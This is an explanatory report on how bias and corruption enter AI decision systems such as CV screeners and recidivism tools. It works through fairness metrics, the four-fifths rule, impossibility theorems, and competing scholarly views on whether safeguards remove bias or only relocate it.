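# Bias and corruption in AI systems: whether safeguards remove them or move them to developers, data and users

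## What bias and corruption are, and where they enter an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now rank job applicants, flag welfare claims for investigation, choose who sees an advert and answer questions about politics. Most use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. A system is biased if it treats some people worse than others for no good reason. It is corrupted if someone with power over it manipulates it for personal benefit. Companies, regulators and researchers have responded with safeguards such as rebalancing data, retraining models, auditing results, having people review the systems' outputs and publishing how the systems work. People disagree about whether these safeguards remove bias and corruption or move them elsewhere.

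### Bias, corruption and misuse

Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups or viewpoints that the context gives no good reason for. A tool that picks housing inspectors and rejects everyone without a driving licence treats two groups differently, but it has a good reason to, because inspectors drive between buildings all day. Rejecting people who live far from city hall is harder to justify. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law, reduces US civil rights law on screening devices to one question: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A system can be badly biased even if nobody who worked on it intended any harm.

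Corruption is the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, and this report concerns cases where the abuser builds, alters or uses an AI system. *Addressing Corrupt Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, defines corrupt use as "the intentional abuse of AI systems for the private benefit of entrusted powerholders" and separates it from unintended consequences. That paper deals with the public sector, where, for instance, someone might program a purchasing system to favour certain vendors. Private recruiters and software engineers also hold entrusted power, so the definition of corruption above covers them too. In an earlier paper for Transparency International, Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill (2022) wrote that a power holder can design a corrupt system, manipulate a legitimate one, or use a legitimate one for a corrupt purpose.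 HSE University's summary of that paper, *A report on corruption risks arising from the use of artificial intelligence*, gives Pegasus as an example of the third route. The spyware was developed to fight terrorism, but officials used it against political opponents and journalists.

Bias and corruption can overlap, and they are hard to tell apart using statistics. If a bribed engineer makes a hiring tool mark women down, the results may look just like those of a tool that learned to do the same from old records. An official who slips five friends past a tool that screens 1,500 people is also corrupt, but this will not change any comparison between groups enough for anyone to notice.

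Misuse means using an AI system for a harmful end. It is broader than corruption because anyone can commit it, not only people who hold entrusted power. A fraudster who has a chatbot write fake job offers to collect bank details misuses it. A minister who commissions AI-generated fake videos of a rival to stay in office commits both misuse and corruption.

### One hiring tool from start to finish

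Suppose a city government needs housing inspectors and gets 1,500 applications a year. It buys a CV-screening tool from a software company. The company is the developer because it builds the system, and the city is the deployer because it uses the system on real people. The example is invented, but most of the biases in it resemble well-documented ones.

The first step is to choose a goal. The city can't give a computer "good inspector" as a goal, so it has to settle for things it can measure. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), calls this step problem formulation, and its guidance describes a job-sifting system that has short commuting time among its aims. In a city where ethnic groups live in different districts, commuting time is a proxy, meaning a permitted variable that carries information about a protected trait such as race. Bias has then entered the system before anyone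 collects a CV. A corrupt official can also intervene at this step, by writing into the specification a requirement for five years' experience at the property firm where his friends work.

Next the developer collects data, in this case CVs from past applicants. If few of them were women, the model has few examples from which to learn what a strong female candidate's CV looks like. Image recognition has had a similar problem. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) reports that about 45% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image-recognition systems, came from the United States and 2.1% from India. A model trained on ImageNet did markedly worse on pictures of, say, bridegrooms from India or Pakistan. Corruption can also enter at this stage. For example, a data clerk could take money to add a few hundred fictitious star inspectors who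 all hold a diploma from the same private college.

Each past case also needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The city uses supervisors' ratings of the inspectors it hired. If supervisors rated women lower for the same work, the model will learn to do so as well, and adding more data won't correct this if the new ratings are biased too. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women, and it improves when she adds records of more female patients. Her co-worker finds that his CV model marks women down, but adding many more women's CVs changes nothing because the human ratings attached to them have the same bias. A dishonest supervisor can also easily corrupt the labels by inflating the ratings of protégés, which leads the model to favour people like them.

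In training, the developer usually sets the program to minimise total errors. If the records contain twice as many men as women, errors about men count for twice as much, and the program loses accuracy on women first. Suresh and Guttag report that shrinking a model to save computing cost can widen such gaps, because a small model preserves frequent patterns at the expense of rare ones. Corruption can also enter during training. Transparency International's *Bribes for bias* uses the term "algorithmic capture" for manipulating a system so that it steadily favours one group. For example, a landlords' association that wanted friendlier inspectors could pay an engineer to give extra weight to its own training course. *Bribes for bias* notes that a bribed person might influence a hundred cases, while a corrupted algorithm can affect millions.

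Then the developer tests the tool. A test set with few women in it will not reveal poor performance on women. Commercial face-analysis products did much worse on dark-skinned women for this sort of reason. Such women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common test collections, so a product could do badly on them and still score well. Corruption can enter at this stage without any technical skill, as when the city employee who signs off the test report accepts a holiday from the vendor.

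At deployment, the city connects the tool to its application website and sets a cut-off score. The people who now apply may differ from those in the old records. In Suresh and Guttag's example, data that represents Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. Anyone with the administrator's password can also lower the cut-off to let a cousin's application through.

Bias and corruption can enter at the last stage, daily use. A recruiter may treat the gap between scores of 71 and 69 as a real difference between applicants. The city may start using the tool to decide promotions, which it wasn't designed to do. Courts have similarly used software that predicts reoffending to help set the length of sentences. A hiring manager can sell applicants a list of the phrases that raise their scores, or override the tool for a friend and blame the computer if questioned. The inspectors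 hired this year then supply the ratings for next year's training, so bias or corruption from any step can enter the system again.

Researchers have documented most of the biases above in real systems, but the bribes and favours are mostly hypothetical. *Bribes for bias*, which dates from ChatGPT's first months, acknowledges that most of the documented harms from AI up to then were unintentional side effects. It adds that developers keep code and training data secret, which makes deliberate bias hard to detect. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such corruption is rare.

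### Two classifications of bias

In 1996, long before CV-screening tools were common, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three categories by where it enters. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates the subject's emergence as its own academic field to about that point. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, like the supervisors' ratings. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, as when the tool cannot read a CV with an unusual layout and scores it as empty. Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, as when the city uses its inspector tool for promotions.

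Suresh and Guttag's list, first circulated in 2019 and published in its final form in 2021, is more detailed and follows the steps of machine learning, which they describe as a chain of functions. A sampling function *s* picks the people in the dataset from the population. Two measuring functions turn real qualities into recorded ones: *r* turns a person's experience into items on a CV, and *t* turns competence into a rating. Training produces *f*, which predicts the rating from the CV. An evaluation function *k* scores *f*, and a final function *h* combines the prediction with everything else that happens in the office to produce a decision. They use "bias" for each source of harm, whereas elsewhere the word means the unfair difference that results.

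| Source | What goes wrong | A repair aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reflects a world that is itself unjust | Sample so that the data departs from the record on purpose |
| Representation bias | *s* picks too few people from some group | Collect more data on that group |
| Measurement bias | *r* or *t* distorts more for one group than another | Choose or record features and labels differently |
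| Aggregation bias | One *f* serves groups for whom the same input means different things | Let the model vary by group |
| Learning bias | The training objective sacrifices some groups' accuracy | Change the objective |
| Evaluation bias | *k*, or the test data, hides poor performance | Report results by subgroup; build better test sets |
| Deployment bias | People use the output in ways *h* did not allow for | Show uncertainty; make the model easier to interpret |

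In this notation, adding more CVs from women changes *s*, but the co-worker's fault was in *t*, so the extra CVs did not correct it. A repair changes only the function it is applied to, and whoever applies it is assuming, usually without saying so, that the other functions are sound.

All seven sources of bias can arise without anyone intending them. Transparency International complains that policy debate generally overlooks intentional misuse, and a checklist based only on the table would overlook it too.

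### Four numbers

Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply to the city, and we could know for certain who would do the job well. Four measures describe how the tool affects these applicants.

- The base rate is the share of a group that has the property the tool predicts. Of the men, 400 would do well, and of the women 200, so the base rate is 40% in both groups.
- The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool passes. It passes 300 men and 90 women, or 30% and 18%.
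- The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For women it is 18 / 30, or 0.6.
- The false positive rate is the share of those without the property whom the tool wrongly credits with it. The tool passes 60 of the 600 unsuitable men (10%) and 15 of the 300 unsuitable women (5%).

A single accuracy figure would not show most of this. The tool is right about 1,140 of the 1,500 applicants (76%), but it rejects 125 of the 200 suitable women (62.5%), compared with 160 of the 400 suitable men (40%).

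A false positive in hiring benefits the applicant, but in criminal justice it can seriously harm the defendant. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had a significantly higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, it marked black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants.

Selection rates are by far the easiest of the four to obtain, since the city only has to count. Nobody observes how rejected applicants would have performed, so base rates and false positive rates in hiring always involve some guesswork. That may be partly why US practice settled on the impact ratio. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse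 impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant. For example, if 3 of 10 men and 1 of 5 women pass, the ratio is 0.67, but one more successful woman would put women ahead. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. As a working definition, adverse impact is a ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant. The city's ratio of 0.6 meets this definition, since chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times.

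The rule's arithmetic is useful regardless of its legal standing, which is currently uncertain. The EEOC plans to rescind its decades-old guidelines on selection procedures. The National Law Review reported in the middle of the year that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC says the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

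### Telling removal from relocation

Suppose the city then orders a fix. The tool must still pass 390 people, but men and women must pass at the same rate. The developer makes a crude adjustment, passing 40 more women picked at random from those the tool had rejected and dropping the 40 lowest-scoring men it had passed, 30 of whom are unsuitable.

| | Men before | Women before | Men after | Women after |
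|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30% | 18% | 26% | 26% |
| Suitable applicants who pass | 60% | 37.5% | 57.5% | 43.5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% | 5% | 14.3% |

The impact ratio has risen from 0.6 to 1.0. The fall in men's selection rate is not a new bias, because the two groups have the same base rate and nothing about the job justified men's earlier lead. But suitable women are still selected less often than suitable men, and the gap in false positive rates has reversed and widened.

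A fix removes bias or corruption if it lowers the problem where it was and does not raise it elsewhere. It relocates the problem if it lowers it in one place and raises it in another. The question to ask of any fix is therefore whether the total falls, or whether the trouble turns up again in one of four places:

- (a) Another group. The 40 extra places for women might all go to women under 40, while older women do worse than before.
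- (b) Another measure, as with the false positive rate in the table.
- (c) Another stage of the system. A third of the women whom the tool now passes are unsuitable, against about one in nine of the men. If the interviews miss this, women's average ratings will drop, and next year's model will train on those ratings.
- (d) Other people's discretion. Interviewers who hear about the adjustment may start to mark women down on their own account.

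Developers run into (b) most easily when they aim at a legal test. Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe that courts use the four-fifths rule and similar statistical tests retrospectively, to decide whether a practice deserves closer scrutiny, while developers who adopt such a test as a fairness metric build the model to meet it. A model can pass the test while everything the test does not measure stays as bad as it was or gets worse.

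The same question applies to corruption. Suppose a clerk took bribes to move CVs up the pile until the tool ended the practice. Bribery has gone down if nobody else can sell the same favour. If the vendor's engineer now can, the opportunity for bribery has moved from the clerk to the engineer, who may have more potential buyers.

The test is hard to apply. It requires measurements in several places both before and after the fix, because a gap found afterwards may have been there all along. The ICO asks for something similar when it tells organisations to check how a technique affects the whole decision process and whether it introduces other risks. The measurements also have no common unit, so they can't be added up. The table doesn't show how many points of false positive rate an improvement in the impact ratio is worth, and the standard fairness measures can conflict with one another even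 when everyone acts in good faith. Corruption is even harder to measure because it has no equivalent of the impact ratio. Investigators can count the cases they uncover, but that count falls both when officials become more honest and when they get better at hiding corruption.

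## Four views on whether the problem can be removed

The gains and losses from a fix can't be measured in a common unit, so people who study the same systems can disagree about whether fixes work. Most of them hold one of four views, though the labels are rough and some researchers fit more than one. Those who hold the removal view think bias in an algorithm is measurable and largely repairable, more so than bias in a human manager. Those who hold the relocation view think technical repairs hide or move choices that remain social and political. Those who hold the power view trace the problem to whoever controls the system. Those who hold the accountability view expect bias and abuse to keep arising, but think audits, disclosure and liability can limit the harm.

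### The removal view

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from the difficulty of proving discrimination. A woman rejected for a sales job can sue the firm, but she has to show why it rejected her. Managers may lie about their reasons, and they often don't know them. Yet discrimination by people is common. In one experiment, employers called back 34% of white applicants and 14% of otherwise equivalent black applicants.

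An algorithm leaves better evidence because an investigator can examine each choice people made in building it. Kleinberg and his co-authors distinguish the screener, which scores applicants, from the trainer, the program that builds the screener from past records. People choose the outcome to predict, the variables the trainer can use and the training procedure, including its data. The trainer then produces the screener more or less mechanically. If a police force trains its hiring tool on arrest counts, the tool will score applicants who are likely to make many arrests above those who would get on well with residents, and the force can't deny that it chose arrests as the measure.

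The investigator can also rerun the screener with one trait changed, for instance by listing a high-school dropout as a graduate, and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can run this test on a manager. She can also retrain the model herself. If her version predicts much better than the firm's, the firm either did poor work or tampered with the tool. In the city's hiring tool, retraining could expose the engineer bribed by the landlords, but not the clerk who added fictitious inspectors, because a second model trained on the same records would learn the same thing.

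Kleinberg and colleagues also show how to split a gap between two groups into parts. In slightly simplified notation, let *G*₀ be the gap in true performance, *G*₁ the gap in recorded performance, *G*₂ the gap in what the available variables predict about that record, and *G*₃ the gap in the tool's actual scores. Then

*G*₃ = *G*₀ + (*G*₁ − *G*₀) + (*G*₂ − *G*₁) + (*G*₃ − *G*₂).

The first term, *G*₀, is the real difference between the groups, which the paper calls structural disadvantage. The other three are the biases that come from the choice of outcome, the choice of variables and the training. Suppose that men and women make equally good inspectors, but supervisors rate men 6 points higher. CVs leave out some of women's relevant experience, which widens the gap to 8, and careless training widens it to 9. Then 9 = 0 + 6 + 2 + 1, and the city should start with the ratings because they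 add the most. The equation is true of any four numbers, since the middle terms cancel, but *G*₀ is hard to find. If supervisors' ratings are the city's only record of performance, it can't tell biased ratings from a real difference.

Some of the repairs they propose are surprising, such as giving a model data on sex or race. Suppose managers rate salesmen sensibly but give every saleswoman the lowest mark. A model without data on sex has to treat everyone's ratings the same way, so it underrates women, while a model with that data learns to ignore the women's ratings. The researchers tested the idea on survey records of 4,274 white and 469 black students who had gone to college. They simulated admissions in which 14% of the admitted class would end up with a grade average below 2.75. The class was 7% black when the model had no data on race and 19% black when it did, with no more low grades.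 The sample of black students is small, and the researchers expected courts to be uncomfortable with a model that uses race.

Better prediction can also help disadvantaged groups without any fairness adjustment. The same researchers used five years of New York City cases to estimate that courts could detain 42% fewer defendants before trial, with no rise in missed court dates, if they followed an algorithm's risk ranking. Black and Hispanic defendants, who made up nearly nine in ten of those jailed, would gain the most.

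On the removal view, discrimination will therefore become easier to prove and reduce where algorithms make the decisions, provided that laws make organisations keep their data and objectives and open them to inspection. Kleinberg and colleagues call the people who build algorithms the algorithms' "Achilles' heel" and warn that, without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

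### The relocation view

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, object to treating fairness as a property of software. Programmers learn to treat a program as a self-contained unit, described by its inputs and outputs. This works well for sorting a list, but Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness belongs to whole institutions, such as a court or a hiring process, and that looking only at the model leaves out most of the institution. Two of the five researchers, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had themselves helped develop an early method for removing bias from training data.

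"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five traps. Designers fall into one of them, the framing trap, when they leave out the people who use the tool. Suppose a bail tool recommends release for 60% of black defendants and 60% of white ones. Judges overrule one in four of the release recommendations for black defendants and one in ten of those for white defendants, and follow the tool otherwise. The courts then release 45% of black defendants and 54% of white ones, even though the tool recommended release at the same rate for both groups. The estimate of 42% fewer detentions has the same weakness, because it assumes that judges would do what the algorithm recommends.

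Modelling the judges might help, but their behaviour can change once they have the tool, a problem called the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it. A score that measures dangerousness may also lead courts to neglect other aims of punishment, such as rehabilitation. Defendants react too. The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested, and a defendant could easily guess that a low number was safer.

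The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture fairness. Mathematics can't settle which of two conflicting measures to use, and part of what people mean by fairness concerns reasons and procedures. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but firing her for poor work may be legal, even though she loses her job either way. When a hiring test fails the four-fifths rule, the employer can still defend it as job-related, and the applicant can reply that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less.

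Designers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a tool somewhere with different needs, such as by taking a method from CV screening into a bail court, where false positives do far more harm. The last trap is solutionism, the assumption that the answer must involve technology. A court that wants fewer people in jail before trial could instead release those charged with non-violent offences by default.

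Selbst and colleagues ask designers to work through the traps before building anything, beginning with whether a tool is appropriate. They do not conclude that fair machine learning is impossible. But if they are right, a fairness guarantee established on a model will often fail in the court or office that uses the model.

A second version of the relocation view concerns who makes the choices. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, commissioned *Beyond Debiasing* (2021) from Balayn and Gürses, two researchers at Delft University of Technology. They argue that when regulators tell companies to debias their systems, the companies get to decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough. They say this turns a dispute that belongs in a parliament or a court into a company's design decision. They also criticise EU policy papers for assuming that a debiased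 dataset guarantees a fair system, and note that researchers have tested debiasing in only a few areas of life, often with American ideas of discrimination. They would keep debiasing for the narrow uses that suit it. EDRi's summary of the report, *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?*, adds that some systems should not be used however well they perform.

On this view, a company's bias figures could improve while the people affected lose influence over the decisions. This is hard to test because impact ratios don't measure influence.

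### The power view

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) opens with a US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs. The model did its task well, but the task put black patients at a disadvantage. An audit that begins after someone has set the task may approve the task without questioning it. The two media scholars call this risk "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and auditors check the system against that target. The choice then reaches the public with the authority of an audit, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

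To remedy this, they propose adding four questions to every audit of an important system. For the city's hiring tool, these would work roughly as follows.

- Who defined the problem? The city would name the people who chose supervisors' ratings as the target, the alternatives they considered and what would happen without a tool.
- Who controls the system? Its contract with the vendor would guarantee access to change logs and independent testing, and let the city leave without losing its data.
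- Who gains, and who bears the errors? The personnel office may save money while rejected applicants spend weeks correcting mistakes in their files.
- Who can contest the decision? Applicants would need to reach an official who can change the result, and affected groups would have a say in the tool's aims before launch.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want to build these questions into existing procedures. The EU's AI Act already requires some organisations to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, but it only encourages them to involve affected people "where appropriate". Ragnedda and Ruiu expect the objection that auditors should not make policy. They agree with it, but reply that a system's objective is already a policy and that somebody should be held accountable for it.

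If the power view is right, accurate, well-documented systems will keep treating people unjustly where those people can't challenge the system's goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu give no example of a power test that changed a system, so the test is only a proposal for now. The power view may fit corruption better than the other views do, although Ragnedda and Ruiu write about inequality. If an official writes a specification that requires experience at his friends' firm, a tool that follows the specification will apply that requirement. Comparing the requirement with those of other cities could show that it is unusual, but someone would still have to ask who chose it and who benefits.

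### The accountability view

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed that a company's own staff should audit its products before launch, while the company can still change them. Outsiders usually examine a product after it has harmed someone, and often see only its outputs. Staff can examine training data and unfinished models, and can recommend that the company abandon a project.

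Their audit has five stages. The auditors first ask what the system is for and whom it might harm. They then list the people involved and the ways the system could fail, using a method from safety engineering. Next they collect the documents on the data and the model, writing any that are missing. They test the system with inputs meant to make it fail, and finally compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on repairs. The authors apply the audit to two imaginary clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when customers smile. That project can go ahead after the company trains the system on more varied faces and makes some changes to the booth. The other client wants a tool that predicts child abuse. A missed case could lead to a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family, so the company may have to cancel the project.

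The weakness, as Raji and co-authors admit, is that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. Two years later, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) returned to this problem and examined audits in fields such as finance, food safety and pollution control. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. Car owners who could choose their inspectors chose lenient ones. In another study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, though training and peer review made them more consistent.

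The authors conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or a central fund should pay, and that auditors need guaranteed access, common standards and a public register of results. They also recommend narrow questions, since an auditor can get further by asking whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of housing law than by asking "Is there bias?". If the audited company picks and pays the auditor and sets the limits of the audit, the result may hardly differ from an internal audit. The accountability view thus predicts that a law which merely requires audits will achieve little. The authors call this evidence selective, and most of it comes from other industries, where the subject of an audit can be easier to define, as smokestack emissions are compared with a fair hiring decision.

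### Where the views are compatible

Much of this is compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues want outsiders to be able to inspect algorithms, Balayn and Gürses recommend independent bias audits, and Ragnedda and Ruiu call technical auditing "indispensable". Raji and colleagues, who propose internal audits, even quote Selbst's warning about abstraction and tell auditors to look for what the measurements miss.

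Someone who holds the removal view can also accept that safeguards sometimes move bias. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that when US employers could no longer ask about criminal records, they became less willing to hire black applicants, apparently because they used race as a substitute for the missing information. Kleinberg and colleagues take this as a reason to be careful about hiding information from whoever makes the decision. Someone who holds the relocation view could cite the same evidence as a reason not to expect one rule to fix hiring.

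The views can agree that an algorithm's target is faulty. Under Kleinberg's framework, the health-care algorithm's use of cost would count as a bad choice of outcome, to be replaced with a better one. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also ask who had the authority to choose cost and whether patients could have objected. A hospital could replace cost and also investigate these questions.

### The questions that divide them

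One dispute is whether a neutral standard exists for judging a system. Kleinberg and colleagues separate the bias that designers add from real differences between groups, and leave society to decide what to do about the differences. They don't think an algorithm can make that decision, but they think it can quantify the tradeoffs of each option. Selbst and colleagues think the line between added bias and real differences is itself debatable. If women have shorter careers as inspectors because supervisors drive them out, it isn't obvious that the difference in career length lies outside the hiring system.

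The views also differ on whether fixes lower the total amount of bias, partly because their supporters make different comparisons. Supporters of the removal view usually compare an algorithm with a biased manager, while supporters of the relocation view also consider using no tool. The two sides clash most directly over sensitive data, where a regulator can't fully satisfy both. Kleinberg and his colleagues would often let a model use race or sex to correct for biased records. Balayn and Gürses want hard limits on such data, even for debiasing, because collecting it can mean more surveillance of minorities.

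The views also differ on whether anyone can restrain the people who supply the data, build the systems and use them. The removal view relies on records that make developers' choices visible. These records help less if outsiders have planted false data or if people use an uncorrupted system for dishonest purposes. According to the power view, those in control will resist any restraint that leaves them worse off, unless other people can force it on them.

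Finally, they disagree about whether outside checks work. Raji and colleagues think such checks can work if auditors are independent and have the access they need. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, doubts this, arguing that audits risk entrenching the technology industry's power, put the main burden on those with the fewest resources and draw attention away from structural remedies. If the institute is right, better-designed audits could make matters worse by making the industry look accountable.

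## Is there a neutral standard to correct an AI system towards?

Correcting a biased system requires some idea of what an unbiased one would look like. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical measures of equal treatment for tools that sort people, such as hiring software, but several of the most popular measures conflict. Since 2025, the US government has been trying to use its contracts to require chatbots to answer political questions neutrally, but it has found neutrality hard to define.

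### Four ways to treat two groups equally

Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, imagines a tool that screens the CVs of 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified applicants in group A and 20 in group B. An employer could set four different requirements for the tool.

- Demographic parity means that the tool selects the same share of each group, for example 30 people from each. The four-fifths rule is a looser version of this.
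- Equal true positive rates mean that the tool finds the same share of the qualified people in each group. If it finds 80% of them, it selects 40 qualified people from group A and 16 from group B.
- Equal false positive rates mean that the tool wrongly selects the same share of the unqualified people in each group. At 10%, that is 5 people from group A and 8 from group B.
- Equal precision means that a selected person is equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they come from. At 80%, four out of five people selected from each group are qualified.

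People with different roles in hiring care about different measures. A qualified applicant from group B has most reason to care about the true positive rate, since it is her chance of being recommended. A recruiter may care more about precision, the share of recommended applicants who are qualified. If precision is lower for group B, he has a reason to trust the tool less when it recommends someone from that group.

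The argument over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, was largely about which measure to use. ProPublica reported that the program's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, meaning that it had equal precision. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims were true of the same data, and that equal precision made some gap in error rates unavoidable because the two groups had different reoffending rates.

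### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova's argument rests on one equation. For any group, let *p* be the base rate, TPR the true positive rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the precision (the letters stand for "positive predictive value"). A group of *N* people contains *pN* who are qualified and (1 − *p*)*N* who are not. The tool therefore selects TPR × *pN* people rightly and FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* people wrongly. Since PPV is the share of selected people who are qualified, the ratio of wrong selections to right ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV:

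[FPR × (1 − *p*)] / [TPR × *p*] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging this gives

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The equation holds for every group, so if two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the tool produces no false positives.

Suppose Napolitano's imaginary tool has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a precision of 0.8 in both groups, and selects 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. It then selects 10 of the 50 unqualified people in group A and 4 of the 80 in group B. The false positive rates are 20% and 5%, so an unqualified person from group A is four times as likely to be selected. The employer can raise group B's rate to 20% by selecting 12 more unqualified people from that group, but then only half of the people selected from group B are qualified.

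| | Group A | Group B | Group B with a higher false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified people selected | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 32% |

The other options are no better. If group A's false positive rate were lowered to 5% and its precision kept at 80%, the tool would find only 10 of the group's 50 qualified people instead of 40. Demographic parity at 50% would require selecting 50 people from group B, and at least 30 of them would be unqualified because the group has only 20 qualified members.

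In the COMPAS data on 6,150 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who did reoffend. Some critics said ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high-risk" too low, but Chouldechova found a large gap at the higher cut-off too.

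She also calculated how such a gap could affect sentences. Suppose judges add a year to the sentence of every defendant marked high-risk, and that 40% of black defendants who would not reoffend get this mark, compared with 20% of white ones. Black defendants who would not reoffend then serve about ten weeks longer on average than their white counterparts, even though the mark is equally reliable for both groups.

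*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg and Mullainathan later became two of the main defenders of the removal view, as co-authors of *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. The 2016 paper sets three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that among people given a 30% chance of having a property, 30% in each group turn out to have it. People who have the property must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who lack it.

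The core of the proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people with the property and *y* the average score of people without it. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, or *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*

If *x* is less than 1, this gives *p* / (1 − *p*) = *y* / (1 − *x*). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If *x* is 1, then *y* must be 0, and the tool predicts perfectly. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a court that replaced its software with a panel of judges would face the same conflict.

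### How much room there is for compromise

The three conditions can therefore all hold only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Base rates were equal for the city's inspector tool, so women's higher false positive rate after the repair came from a crude fix, not a mathematical limit. Outcomes such as job performance and reoffending can't be predicted perfectly because they depend on events that haven't happened yet.

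Few people need the measures to be exactly equal, though. An employer might accept a gap of a few percentage points. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If the three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. How much room this leaves for compromise depends on how large a gap counts as "nearly".

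Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tried to find out. They let precision and both error rates differ between two groups by up to 5 percentage points, and counted the combinations of rates that were arithmetically possible. There were many whenever the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and the researchers say that differences of 10 to 15 points are common. When they replaced precision with overall accuracy, they could give the answer as a formula. If the tolerance is *γ* and the base rates differ by *d*, the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that fit is

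4*γ*/*d* − 4*γ*²/*d*²

With a tolerance of 0.05 and base rates of 50% and 20%, that is about 56%. Many of these combinations describe tools too inaccurate for anyone to buy, because a tool that is wrong half the time for everyone still treats both groups alike.

A more accurate tool also eases the conflict. Suppose a better CV screener still finds 80% of the qualified people in both groups but wrongly selects only 3 people from group A and 2 from group B. The false positive rates are now 6% and 2.5%, and precision is 93% and 89%, so the groups differ by less than 5 points on each of these measures. But the tool selects 43 people from group A and 18 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.42, which fails the four-fifths rule. Even a perfect tool would fail it, because it would select 50 and 20, a ratio of 0.40.

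Bell and colleagues also tested real records to see whether any list of people could meet all three limits without losing precision. In New York employment data, such lists existed at every length for both sex and race. No list of any length worked for a German exam in Ukraine, where the outcome applied to 27% of rural students and 9% of urban ones. None worked for a Ukrainian-language exam either, although the gap was much smaller (4% of female students and 11% of male ones), because compromise gets harder when base rates are far from 50%. It also gets harder with narrower groups, such as black women, since their base rates tend to differ more. The program that drew up the lists used the actual outcome of every case, which a real tool wouldn't have, so the experiment shows that fair lists often exist but not that a real tool could find them.

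In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and two colleagues at LinkedIn (2022) describe a method that could be used on a real tool. It adjusts a finished model's outputs to come as close as possible to demographic parity, equal error rates and equal precision at the same time. In their experiments, all three improved with little loss of performance. This is good evidence that developers who aim at a single measure often give up more than they have to.

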